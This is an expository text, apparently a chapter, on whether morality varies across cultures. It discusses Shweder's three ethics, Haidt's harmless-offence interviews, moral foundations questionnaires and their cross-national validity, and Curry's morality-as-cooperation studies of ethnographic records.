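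In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and morality protects the freedom to pursue them. People who reason this way talk about harm, rights and justice, which Turiel also uses to define morality. Someone might say that the widow should eat what she likes because it is her own life, or that she should not because her husband's spirit will suffer.

In the ethics of community, a person holds a position in a group, such as a family, caste or nation, that has its own history and reputation. Moral rules protect the group and the roles within it, and people usually justify these rules by appealing to duty, respect, loyalty and obedience. On this view, the widow should not eat fish because she is still a wife, and a wife in mourning does not eat it.

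In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who can become purer or more degraded. Morality protects the soul and the sacred order, and people speak of sin, sanctity, pollution and what is natural. Hindu purity rules and the rules about food, sex and menstruation in Leviticus are highly developed examples. On this view, eating the fish would make the widow impure, even if nobody else were affected.

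Shweder's scheme classifies the reasons people give for moral judgments rather than the acts they judge, so a single act can fall under all three ethics. Two communities might give the same three kinds of reasons and still disagree about which acts are wrong, or they might condemn the same act for different reasons.

### Harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to meet Turiel's objections by asking people about acts that hurt nobody and whether they agreed that nobody was hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and much poorer Recife. Half were young adults and half were children aged ten to twelve. In each city, half of each age group came from a well-off background and the rest from a poor one.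 All the well-off adults were university students.

The adults heard five stories. A woman cuts up her old flag to clean her bathroom. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but then doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister secretly kiss passionately on the mouth. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. The children heard similar stories, but not the one about the chicken.

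For each story, interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it, and whether it would be all right for one country to have the custom and another not to. The table shows how often adults called the custom wrong wherever it occurred, and which of Shweder's ethics they used in their explanations. For the second column, Haidt and colleagues excluded cases in which the participant mentioned a victim or did not say the act would bother them.

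| Adults | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, harmless and offensive cases only | Autonomy reasons | Community reasons | Divinity reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 14% | 10% | 59% | 11% | 9% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63% | 60% | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 29% | 28% | 39% | 22% | 14% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64% | 79% | 23% | 32% | 14% |
| Recife, students | 26% | 33% | 37% | 21% | 12% |
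| Recife, poorer | 70% | 76% | 15% | 29% | 7% |

Removing the cases with a supposed victim made little difference to the pattern. The adult groups also did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm, so hidden beliefs about victims are unlikely to explain why poorer participants were stricter. This answers Turiel's first objection, at least for these stories. As for the second, Philadelphians distinguished clearly between pushing a child off a swing and breaking a school uniform rule, as Turiel's participants had.

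Haidt and colleagues expected answers to differ by both city and social class, but among adults the city made little difference. Students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer people in their own city. Class overlapped with race in Philadelphia, where the poorer participants were all Black and the well-off ones all white. But in Porto Alegre all the participants were white, and the gap between classes was still 35 percentage points. A researcher who interviewed only students would have concluded that people in all three cities mostly tolerate harmless offences, which is the problem Awad pointed out with samples of educated people.

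The city mattered more among children. Of the poorer children in Recife, 87% said that ignoring a uniform rule was wrong everywhere and 80% said the same of eating with one's hands, even though the interviewer had first explained that customs may differ between countries. All of them condemned pushing a child off a swing, but their answers about moral and conventional offences did not differ significantly.

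Haidt and colleagues also compared two predictors of whether a participant would call an act universally wrong. In the groups that tolerated most of the acts, the better predictor was whether the participant thought someone was hurt. In the stricter groups, it was whether the participant would be bothered to see the act. Participants in the stricter groups sometimes struggled to explain their judgments, and one child suggested that the flag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues took this as a sign that people may condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards. If so, the belief that fish inflames widows could be a result of the rule as well as a reason for it, and the fact that people hold the belief would not show that their judgment depends on it.

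The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two weaknesses in the interviews. Turiel's colleagues do not accept the question about punishment as a test of moral judgment, because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt left out the question about whether an authority could permit the act. The table uses only the question about other countries, so the first criticism does not affect it, but the second does. Berniūnas and colleagues asked both of Turiel's questions in Ulan Bator and Shenyang, and they also found that participants gave the moral signature to many acts they called harmless. Two such studies are limited evidence, and the encyclopedia considers the question unsettled.

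### A different morality or an earlier stage

Even if poorer Brazilians do moralize harmless acts, they may not have a different concept of morality. As Haidt (1992) explains in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, Turiel's teacher Lawrence Kohlberg believed that people first respect rules for their own sake and later, if they develop far enough, ask whether the rules protect anyone's rights or welfare. He thought that an authoritarian upbringing slows this development, and that such an upbringing is more common in poor families and undemocratic societies. His theory therefore predicts two of the main results in Brazil and Philadelphia, that poorer people are stricter than richer ones and that children are stricter than adults.

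The evidence from Bhubaneswar fits Kohlberg's theory less well. Adults there, including Brahmans, treated rules about food and dress as universal obligations, just as children did. If this were an early stage, some adults should have moved past it. Kohlberg could reply that the whole society holds people back, but he would then need a reason independent of his theory to consider American students' outlook more mature. John Snarey reviewed 44 studies in 27 cultures and suggested that Kohlberg's criteria for advanced moral thinking miss other forms of it, such as the Hindu emphasis on the value of all living things.

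In *The Cultural Development Of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics*, the psychologist Lene Jensen, who worked with Shweder on the three ethics, describes how each develops without treating any one as the goal. She proposes that reasoning about autonomy appears early in life and remains important. Reasoning about community also appears early but increases with age, as people become responsible first to their families and later to friends, workplaces and society. Reasoning about divinity depends most on culture. Jensen expects children to use it little before adolescence where people think of God as remote and abstract, but they may use it much sooner where the sacred is part of daily routine. She acknowledges that there is less research on divinity than on the other two.

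The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia do not fit Jensen's claim about community. Children used community reasons in 34% of their explanations and adults in 24%, while autonomy reasons were more common among adults. This is weak evidence against Jensen, because half the adults were university students and the adults also had to explain what was wrong with the chicken story. Jensen also allows that autonomy reasoning may decline with age in cultures that strongly discourage self-interest. Exceptions like this make the account more realistic, but also harder to refute unless researchers specify in advance which cultures the exceptions cover.

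Jensen has better evidence about differences within countries. In a 1998 study, she interviewed 80 religious liberals and conservatives in India and the United States about their own experiences and about issues such as divorce and suicide during terminal illness. In both countries, liberals gave more autonomy reasons and conservatives gave more divinity reasons, while both groups used community reasons about equally. Indians and Americans with the same religious outlook differed in few ways. Jensen's later *Moral Development in a Global World* brings together research on the three ethics, including a study of young adults in five countries and one of Hmong and American evangelical families.

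### Shared reasons and shared concepts

Researchers have found all three kinds of reasons in India, the United States, Brazil, Finland and the Philippines, in proportions that vary by country, religion and class. These findings fit constrained variation well if its dimensions are kinds of reasons and its weights are how often people use them. They are weaker evidence that every culture has three corresponding moral concepts, partly because researchers after Shweder usually began with his three categories and sorted people's answers into them.

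A third of adults' explanations fell outside the three ethics, and among poorer adults in Recife almost half did. Haidt and colleagues had to add a category for the 11% of explanations that simply restated the rule, for example that it's wrong to eat your dog, and they could not code another 22% at all. Most of the uncodable answers had no clear moral content, but some did, such as "because he broke his promise". Haidt and colleagues could not tell whether this referred to a contract between individuals, a duty within the family or a rule learned in childhood. Breaking a promise was one of the few offences that people in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park had agreed about, but it has no obvious place in the scheme.

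Coding rules also affect where the boundaries fall. Haidt and colleagues assigned every mention of a harmful consequence to autonomy, out of respect for Turiel's arguments. By that rule, a Hindu who says the widow's meals will make her husband's spirit suffer is using the same ethics of autonomy as a Philadelphia student who says she has a right to eat what she likes. A coder who considered the beliefs about spirits and marriage behind the Hindu's answer might well choose divinity or community.

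The category of divinity is especially broad, covering answers about sin, human dignity and the natural order as well as answers that an act is disgusting. Haidt and colleagues rarely found it outside the chicken story. A student who is disgusted by that story and a Brahman who thinks fish pollutes a widow would receive the same code, although the student may have no idea of pollution and may not believe in a soul. Jensen's religious conservatives are closer to each other. Both Hindus and Christians said that God gives life and only God should take it, but one Hindu worried about losing reincarnation and one Christian about losing a reward in heaven. They give the same kind of reason and reach the same verdict on suicide. To find out whether they also share a concept, a researcher would have to ask each of them what else it forbids, and the Christian is unlikely to say that it forbids a widow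 to eat fish.

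## Moral foundations and the attempt to measure them everywhere

Shweder's three ethics classify the reasons people give for their judgments, but some people Haidt interviewed in Brazil and Philadelphia condemned an act and then struggled to find a reason. Haidt came to think that the reactions behind the reasons mattered more. In 2004 he and Craig Joseph reviewed research in anthropology and psychology and proposed that cultures build their moralities from five concerns, which they called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have since used questionnaires based on moral foundations theory in hundreds of studies and dozens of cultures, producing a large body of evidence on whether one division of values fits people everywhere.

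### What the theory claims

Wild, Fobi and Möhring, in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), distinguish four claims in the theory. The first, innate preparedness, is that people are born with a rough draft of morality, which makes some concerns easier to acquire than others. The second, cultural learning, is that upbringing and experience revise this draft, so adults in different societies end up with different moralities. The third, intuitionism, is that people usually reach a moral verdict quickly, without deliberate thought, and reason about it afterwards. The fourth, pluralism, is that morality has several basic concerns, and no single one, such as Kohlberg's justice, underlies the rest.

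Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Moral judgments might be quick and still all respond to perceived harm, as some of Haidt's rivals think. Several separate concerns might exist because every society has reason to teach them, without being innate. Together, the claims are a version of constrained variation in which the foundations are the dimensions and cultures differ in how much weight they give each one.

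*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists five criteria that the founders of moral foundations theory set for admitting a foundation. People must commonly raise the concern when they judge conduct that does not affect them, as in gossip, and they must react to violations with automatic feeling. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it, for example from infants or other primates, and an existing evolutionary model must explain why humans would have it. A society with no concern for purity would therefore not disqualify purity as a foundation, although it would count against including purity in a universal core.

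Atari and colleagues now define six foundations, because they divide fairness into equality and proportionality.

| Foundation | What the intuitions are about | A statement from the newer questionnaire, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others | Everyone should comfort people who are having a hard time |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Society would have fewer problems if incomes were equal |
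| Proportionality | Reward in proportion to merit or contribution | Harder workers should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Everyone should defend their country if it calls on them |
| Authority | Deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions | Obeying one's parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is an important virtue |

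In the original scheme, care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the "binding" foundations, because they hold groups together.

### How answers can be evidence of concepts

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, had 30 items, six for each foundation. In half of them, participants rated how relevant a consideration was to their judgments of right and wrong, for example whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rated their agreement with statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if this harms no one. A participant's score for each foundation was the average of the six answers.

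Scores show how much people value each foundation, but the correlations between items are better evidence of how people divide up morality. Suppose people who value compassion also tend to worry about cruelty to animals, but are no more likely than anyone else to value obedience. The answers about compassion and animals then seem to express one concern, and the answers about obedience another. Factor analysis is a way of testing such groupings. For standardized items that each belong to one foundation, the expected correlation between items i and j is

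$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j \phi$$

where each λ is an item's loading on its own foundation and φ is the correlation between the two foundations. If both items belong to the same foundation, φ is 1. With loadings of 0.7, two care items should correlate at 0.49. A care item and an authority item should correlate at only 0.15 if the foundations correlate at 0.3. But if the foundations correlate at 0.97, the figure rises to 0.48, and the answers give almost no sign that care and authority are separate.

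This evidence is indirect, because the correlations describe how people differ from one another, not how any one person groups acts. If everyone in a village condemned theft and blasphemy equally strongly, their answers would not vary, so there would be no correlation to find, even if the villagers considered the two offences very different. In a country where churchgoers oppose both gambling and divorce, answers about the two will correlate, even though churchgoers see them as distinct.

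### Thirty societies against twenty-seven

A short form of the questionnaire has 20 items, four for each foundation. Doğruyol and colleagues analysed answers from 30 societies. They reported in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) that the same five factors appeared in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, although the loadings differed. Two psychologists at the University of Oregon used the same 20 items with students in 27 countries and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

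The Oregon researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and test it on the next. In all nine countries of the first set, including the United States and Germany, at least one pair of foundations had an estimated correlation above 1. No real correlation can exceed 1, so such an estimate usually means the model has more factors than the answers can support. When the researchers let the items regroup, only 10 of the 20 loaded most strongly on the intended foundation. The regrouped model ran in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine.

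They also tested measurement invariance across the six countries surveyed, using the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is a common standard. The index was 0.87 when they required only the same grouping of items, 0.82 when they also required equal loadings, and 0.62 when they required equal intercepts. These figures are too low to justify using the short form to rank countries by their average scores.

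The conclusions differ partly because the teams grouped people differently. As Atari and colleagues point out, the 30-society study compared two blocs, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, whereas the Oregon researchers began with each country separately. Pooling countries can produce a factor that exists in none of them. Suppose Indonesians agree more than Koreans with all four purity items, but within each country the answers to those items are unrelated. The items will correlate in a pooled sample, because anyone who agrees with one of them is more likely to be Indonesian. Comparing blocs risks this error unless the researchers first remove the differences between countries.

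The teams also based their conclusions on different levels of invariance. Doğruyol and colleagues called the model stable because the same five factors appeared, which is configural invariance, but the loadings were unequal, so metric invariance failed. Even this favourable study therefore does not justify comparing average scores. The teams' real disagreement is over whether the five factors appear at all.

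Both teams used the short form, so the questionnaire's length does not explain why they disagreed. It may help explain why the Oregon result differs from the original validation, which gave 30 items to visitors to YourMorals.org who wanted to learn about their own morality. The Oregon researchers used paid participants and a fixed order of questions, which can make answers to neighbouring items more alike. With only two items per foundation in each format, they also couldn't separate the effects of format and content. But careless students are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a different questionnaire, designed by an international team, worked much better with the same participants.

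The country-by-country test is more relevant to a claim about all cultures, but it shows only that 20 particular items failed, and people may still have the five concerns. The failures also don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Atari and colleagues mention a British study in which two factors, "compassion" and "traditionalism", seemed to account for the answers. Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) had earlier compared Iran with the United States in *Foundations of morality in Iran*. They found that the full questionnaire failed even the configural test, and they had trouble translating some items, including one about acts that are wrong because they are "unnatural".

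### The second questionnaire

Atari and colleagues responded to these problems with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They wrote 116 statements, tested them in the United States and India, and shortened the list in stages with further samples that included people in Iran, Ecuador and China. In 2021, 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each, rated the 50 statements that remained. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and participants rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. With a later sample that included Canadians, the project covers 25 populations.

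The six foundations fit these answers better than the original five usually fit answers to the old questionnaire, but how well they fit depends on the test. The comparative fit index was 0.979 when Atari and colleagues pooled all 19 nations and let each statement load on several foundations. It was 0.896 when they treated the nations as separate groups, although two other measures of fit were within the usual limits. The lower figure is more informative here, for the same reason that the Oregon test was more informative than a comparison of blocs.

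Within each nation, the researchers measured how consistently people answered the six statements about each foundation. Values above 0.70 are conventionally acceptable, and every foundation exceeded that in every nation, from 0.73 for purity in Japan to 0.95 for equality in Switzerland. To test whether scores were comparable between nations, they used alignment, which looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across nations and only a few differ a lot. By a common rule of thumb, researchers can compare nations' averages if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts are unequal.

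| Foundation | Average consistency within nations | Unequal loadings | Unequal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 0% | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.89 | 0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.83 | 0% | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.86 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.82 | 2.6% | 39.5% |

Purity fails the test, and loyalty narrowly passes. Purity's failure is awkward because its scores rose more than any other foundation's with cultural distance from the United States. The widest gaps in purity scores are probably real. Egypt averaged 4.19 and Ireland 2.51, and a few badly matched statements could hardly account for a difference that large. A smaller gap, such as the one between Mexico (2.81) and Chile (2.54), could easily come from such statements.

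### Equality and proportionality

Suppose Ana picks 30 crates of apples and Ben picks 10, and the farmer pays them $400 in total. If they share the money equally, each gets $200. If they share it in proportion to their work, Ana gets $300 and Ben gets $100. English speakers can call either division fair. The original questionnaire had a single fairness score, which correlated with both equality and proportionality.

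People's scores on equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated in the 19 nations, with an average correlation of 0.21 and a range from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The two are therefore neither one concern, which would produce a strong positive correlation, nor opposite ends of one scale, which would produce a strong negative one. Atari and colleagues suggest that the two concerns are more independent in WEIRD societies, but the association they found was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, which is compatible with no association.

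The result is good evidence that "fair" covers two concerns. But all six equality statements are about money, rewards or resources, while the definition of equality also includes equal treatment. A person who wants equal votes and equal trials for everyone but doesn't mind large differences in income would get a low equality score.

The theory's founders insist that morality is plural but have never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, so they can divide fairness and accept a sixth. That flexibility is reasonable while researchers are still identifying the dimensions, but it makes constrained variation harder to refute. Finding that two sets of answers are distinct does not by itself satisfy any of the founders' criteria for a foundation. Adults could distinguish equal pay from merit pay because they have heard politicians argue about it, without any innate preparedness for either.

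### The same items with different neighbours

Even where people's answers form the same six groups, the groups may relate to each other differently. Atari and colleagues drew a network for each nation, linking two foundations if people who valued one also tended to value the other, after allowing for the remaining four. In the United States, answers to the original questionnaire from 262,629 visitors to YourMorals.org formed two clusters, with care and fairness almost unconnected to loyalty, authority and purity. The MFQ-2 produced a similar division among Americans, with proportionality in the same cluster as loyalty, authority and purity.

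Most other nations did not have this division. In 16 of the 19, the foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality and purity formed a pair. Authority had the strongest connections in 14 nations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Care generally had stronger connections in nations culturally further from the United States. With about 205 people per nation, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

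The American division is also absent in a larger sample from Ghana. Wild and colleagues analysed 1,049 trainee teachers' answers to the MFQ-2 and found that a six-factor model fitted well, with an index of 0.980. But the individualizing and binding groups correlated at 0.97, which made them almost indistinguishable, and even a single-factor model reached 0.956. The exception was equality, which was only weakly connected to the individualizing group it supposedly belongs to.

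A teacher in Auckland and a teacher in Accra might give identical answers to the six statements about care. In Auckland those answers might help predict the teacher's views on equal incomes, while in Accra they might better predict views on obedience and loyalty. This difference has two possible explanations, with different implications for whether the teachers share a concept of care.

The teachers may have the same concept of care but live in different societies. If churches preach compassion and obedience in the same sermons, people who accept them will score high on both without thinking that compassion is a form of obedience. Alternatively, the two communities may mean different things by care. If care is mainly something elders owe their dependants, who repay it with loyalty, then ignoring a junior relative's pain is a worse failure of care than ignoring a stranger's, and possibly a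 different kind of failure. Only in this second case would the communities draw the boundaries of care differently.

The MFQ-2 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its care statements refer to people who suffer without specifying their relation to the participant. Researchers could describe a cousin, an employee, a foreigner and an enemy in the same distress and ask participants whether walking past each one is the same wrong. Without such a test, different neighbours are a reason to look for a difference in concepts but do not establish one. Treating every difference in connections as a difference in concepts would be too strict, just as identity by extension was.

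### Predicting what people find inappropriate

If the foundations are real dimensions of moral judgment, a society's priorities among them should predict its judgments of ordinary behaviour. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a test of this on 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and cursing, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library and a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Some participants also chose the main objection a disapproving person would have to the behaviour, such as that it was inconsiderate, vulgar or lacking in sense.

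To measure moral priorities, the researchers wrote nine dilemmas that set an individualizing concern against a binding one. In one, someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their kin. Societies that favoured the individualizing side scored high on what the researchers call individualistic morality. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

The researchers linked inconsiderate behaviour to care and vulgar behaviour to purity. They predicted that societies high in individualistic morality would be more permissive overall, because they value liberty. They expected these societies to be especially permissive about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and about behaviour that makes no sense in a particular situation. They based the last prediction on the idea that people who rely less on traditional authorities are quicker to treat what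 is odd as wrong, rather than on any moral foundation.

All the predictions held. Across the 71 societies in the preregistered sample, individualistic morality explained 57% of the variance between societies in overall permissiveness, based on their average ratings. The figure does not measure how well one can predict the rating of a particular behaviour. The standardized effect was 0.13 for overall permissiveness, and the more specific effects were much smaller, at about −0.05 for inconsiderate behaviour and 0.02 for vulgar behaviour.

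The weak result for vulgarity matters because the link to purity is one of moral foundations theory's most distinctive predictions. The main result might be explained by secular liberalism instead. Scores for individualistic morality correlated at 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at −0.83 with belief in God. Even without the theory, one might expect secular, liberal societies to be more relaxed about singing on a bus. The main effect remained when the researchers controlled for national wealth, but that does not show that foundations predict norms better than secular liberalism does.

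The study may be more useful as evidence about whether societies classify behaviour in the same way. People in different societies ranked the 150 combinations in a similar order. They also largely agreed about what was wrong with each one, for example that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. When the researchers divided the societies into halves with high and low individualistic morality, the halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. Constrained variation predicts this pattern, in which people put the same behaviour in the same categories but weigh the categories differently. However, participants chose from a short list of problems. Each half also combines dozens of societies, so a few societies that classify behaviour quite differently could go unnoticed.

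### Categories written in advance

A common objection to all these studies is that researchers who write the statements can only confirm their own categories. The way the MFQ-2 was built partly supports this objection. Atari and colleagues wrote statements for six foundations and discarded those that did not fit. After surveying people in 19 nations, they dropped another 14 of the 50 statements for loading on more than one foundation, then measured the fit of the remaining 36 in the same people's answers. A statement that tied care to authority would probably have been dropped, even if people in some cultures consider the two inseparable.

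Choosing which statements to keep also changed what the foundations cover. The original 116 statements, listed in the supplement to Atari and colleagues' paper, included four about loyalty to one's family. None of the four is in the final version, whose six loyalty statements concern countries, communities and a sports team. A woman who is devoted to her brothers but feels no loyalty to the state could therefore score low on loyalty. Other researchers have found that, among British and American participants, the MFQ-2's loyalty statements separate into a group factor and a national one.

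Defenders can reply that a questionnaire written in advance may still fail, as the short form did in the Oregon study's 27 countries. The six factors have also reappeared in people who had no part in selecting the statements. Besides the Ghanaian result, Dogruyol, Velioglu and colleagues (2024) found support for the six-factor structure in Turkey. These replications make it unlikely that the six groups are just a product of how the statements were selected, but they do not show that there are only six. After testing the original questionnaire, the Iranian study looked for further categories in what people said in their own words, and identified *qeirat* that way.

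The samples are another weakness. Visitors to YourMorals.org volunteered and answered in English, and online panels tend to miss people with little schooling. The 19-nation survey matched national populations by age and gender more closely than student samples do, but its participants in Kenya and Nigeria answered in English. The Ghanaian participants were all at one university, and at least 55% of those in the everyday-norms survey were students.

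In the everyday-norms study, students and others differed negligibly in their moral priorities, and national scores for acceptance of abortion, homosexuality and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those from representative surveys. This suggests that the samples rank countries in roughly the right order, but it does not show that farmers who never finished school group moral concerns as students do. The gap between social classes in Haidt's own interviews is a reason to doubt that they do.

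### Whether purity is one thing

Purity is the foundation in most serious doubt. Its definition includes both bodily and spiritual contamination, so its six MFQ-2 statements cover chastity, virginity, an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish, the sacredness of the body, natural medicine and foul language. But the purity factor mostly reflects attitudes to sex. The statements about chastity and virginity loaded on it at 0.84 and 0.79, and the one about the fetish at 0.48, while the other three loaded at 0.29 or less. The statement about natural medicine loaded almost as strongly on equality as on purity.

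Purity is also less connected to disgust than one might expect, given that its evolutionary explanation begins with avoiding disease. In a further, mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues found that purity correlated at 0.72 with religiosity but only 0.40 with sensitivity to disgust. Authority and loyalty correlated with disgust at 0.31 and 0.30, so disgust hardly distinguishes purity from the other binding foundations. In Ghana, where most of the trainee teachers were religious, answers to the six purity statements had a consistency of only 0.58, the lowest of any foundation.

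A defender of purity as a universal foundation could say that the statements used to measure it are badly chosen but the concern behind them is real. People everywhere might be born with the same readiness to feel that some things defile a person, and then learn to apply it to different things, such as food, sex, corpses or speech. That would explain why purity statements fit together less well across nations than statements about care. But people would then share the feeling without agreeing on what defiles a person, which supports innate preparedness much better than it supports a universal concept of purity.

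Purity is about as broad as Shweder's ethics of divinity. The everyday-norms researchers extended it further by linking it to vulgarity, though they acknowledge that vulgar behaviour might also count as harm because it offends people. Researchers could test whether concerns such as food, sex, swearing and the treatment of the dead belong together by writing several statements about each. If people in Bhubaneswar who are strict about widows eating fish are no stricter than their neighbours about swearing or virginity, purity will have to be divided, as fairness was.

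## Cooperation as the source of a universal core

Moral foundations theory does not determine how many foundations there are. Oliver Scott Curry, a researcher at Oxford, instead derives moral categories from the problems people must solve to live together. If those problems are the same everywhere, morality should have a universal core.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) calls this theory morality-as-cooperation and defines morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. Cooperation here means any interaction from which all parties can gain, unlike a poker game, where one player wins what another loses. Some solutions may be instincts, while others are rules and institutions that people invented.

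The theory covers seven kinds of behaviour. People help their kin because genes for helping relatives can spread if the relatives benefit enough, even if the helper does not gain. They help their group because many tasks, such as hunting large animals, require coordination. They return favours because exchange breaks down if some people take without giving. The other four behaviours settle conflicts over food, land or mates without a ruinous fight. Rivals can display their strength, which makes bravery a virtue, and the weaker one can defer. They can also divide what they both want, or leave it to whoever had it first.

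Curry and colleagues predict that people in every culture will consider all seven behaviours morally good. Moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for kin, reciprocity, bravery or property. It includes care and purity, which Curry and colleagues do not expect to be distinct categories because neither corresponds to a particular kind of cooperation.

### From a problem to a rule

Respect for possession shows how a rule might follow from a problem. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed contests between animals with a game now known as hawk-dove. Suppose two people want the fruit of one tree, which is worth 10 to either. If both fight, each is as likely to win as to lose, and the harm from injuries outweighs the value of the fruit. If both yield, they share it. The table shows what each choice earns.

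| | The other person fights | The other person yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −5 | 10 |
| Yield | 0 | 5 |

A person does best by fighting an opponent who will yield and yielding to one who will fight. When people cannot tell which kind of opponent they are facing, the population settles where each person fights half the time. Fighting then has an average payoff of ½(−5) + ½(10) = 2.5, and yielding has the same average payoff, ½(0) + ½(5) = 2.5, so nobody gains by changing how often they fight.

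Now suppose everyone fights for a tree they reached first and yields if the other person got there first. Nobody gets hurt, and people who arrive first half the time earn 5 on average, twice as much as before. Nobody gains by being the only one to break this rule. Someone who always fights will earn 10 when first but −5 when second, an average of 2.5. Someone who always yields will earn 5 when first, because the latecomer yields too, and nothing when second, which also averages 2.5.

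However, other rules fit the same numbers. The averages would be identical if the younger person always yielded to the older one and everyone was the older one in half of their encounters. An elder who took fruit from the young man who found it would then be entitled to it, though he would be stealing under a rule that favors possession. Curry's list includes both rules, as respect for possession and deference to superiors. The game explains why a society needs some rule for these disputes, but not which rule it will have. It therefore supports constrained variation better than a core with fixed boundaries.

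### Sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested their prediction on 60 well-documented societies from six regions, including the Maasai, the Hopi and the Highland Scots. The sample comes from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed every paragraph by topic. For each society the archive has at least 1,200 pages, some of them by an ethnographer who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected the paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and found others by keyword, for a total of 3,460.

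Coders then decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They counted a behaviour as good if people reportedly considered it a duty or thought it shameful to neglect. Curry and Mullins read all the paragraphs, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 they had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three coders then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

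They ended up with 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was good.

| Behaviour | Observations of approval | Societies with at least one (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping the group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |
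| Respecting possession | 218 | 54 (90%) |

The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs report that the Chuuk approve of respecting property, and Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as one cooperative value overriding another.

The coding rules made approval easy to find, since merely mentioning "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. The codebook also described respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least", so a passage praising cattle raids on an enemy did not have to count against the theory. Even so, the coders disagreed only about whether a passage expressed a judgment at all, never about whether that judgment was approval or disapproval. Looser rules might have changed the number of observations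 but would probably not have revealed a society that condemns helping one's brother.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading thousands of paragraphs is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, had a computer count words instead. For each of the seven values, they listed words and phrases that describe people upholding or violating it. They added suggestions from colleagues, then related words from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary. The list for reciprocity includes "give-and-take", and the list for violations of family values includes "deadbeat dad". Each paragraph's score for a value was the percentage of the paragraph's words that appeared on that value's lists. They scored 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

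To validate the method, Alfano and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted the earlier hand coding. The predictions were right about 80% of the time, but a program that never detected family values would have been right about them 94% of the time, because the hand coders found them in only 138 of the 2,436 test paragraphs. The word count picked out 110 of those 138, but also 469 paragraphs in which the hand coders had found none. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

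These errors make the word count overestimate how common most of the values are. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, where hand coders found it in 15%, and in 43% of the 196 new ones. Alfano and colleagues argue that the word count errs about equally in both groups, so the values must be about equally common in both. That is plausible for property, which the word count found in 85% of the original societies and hand coders found in 90%. For fairness, the error is too large for the comparison between the groups to mean much.

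Regions differed only slightly by the study's measure of effect size, which was at most 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some averages differed noticeably. For example, words for heroism, which here includes generosity as well as bravery, made up 0.91% of the text about Europe and 0.27% of the text about North America.

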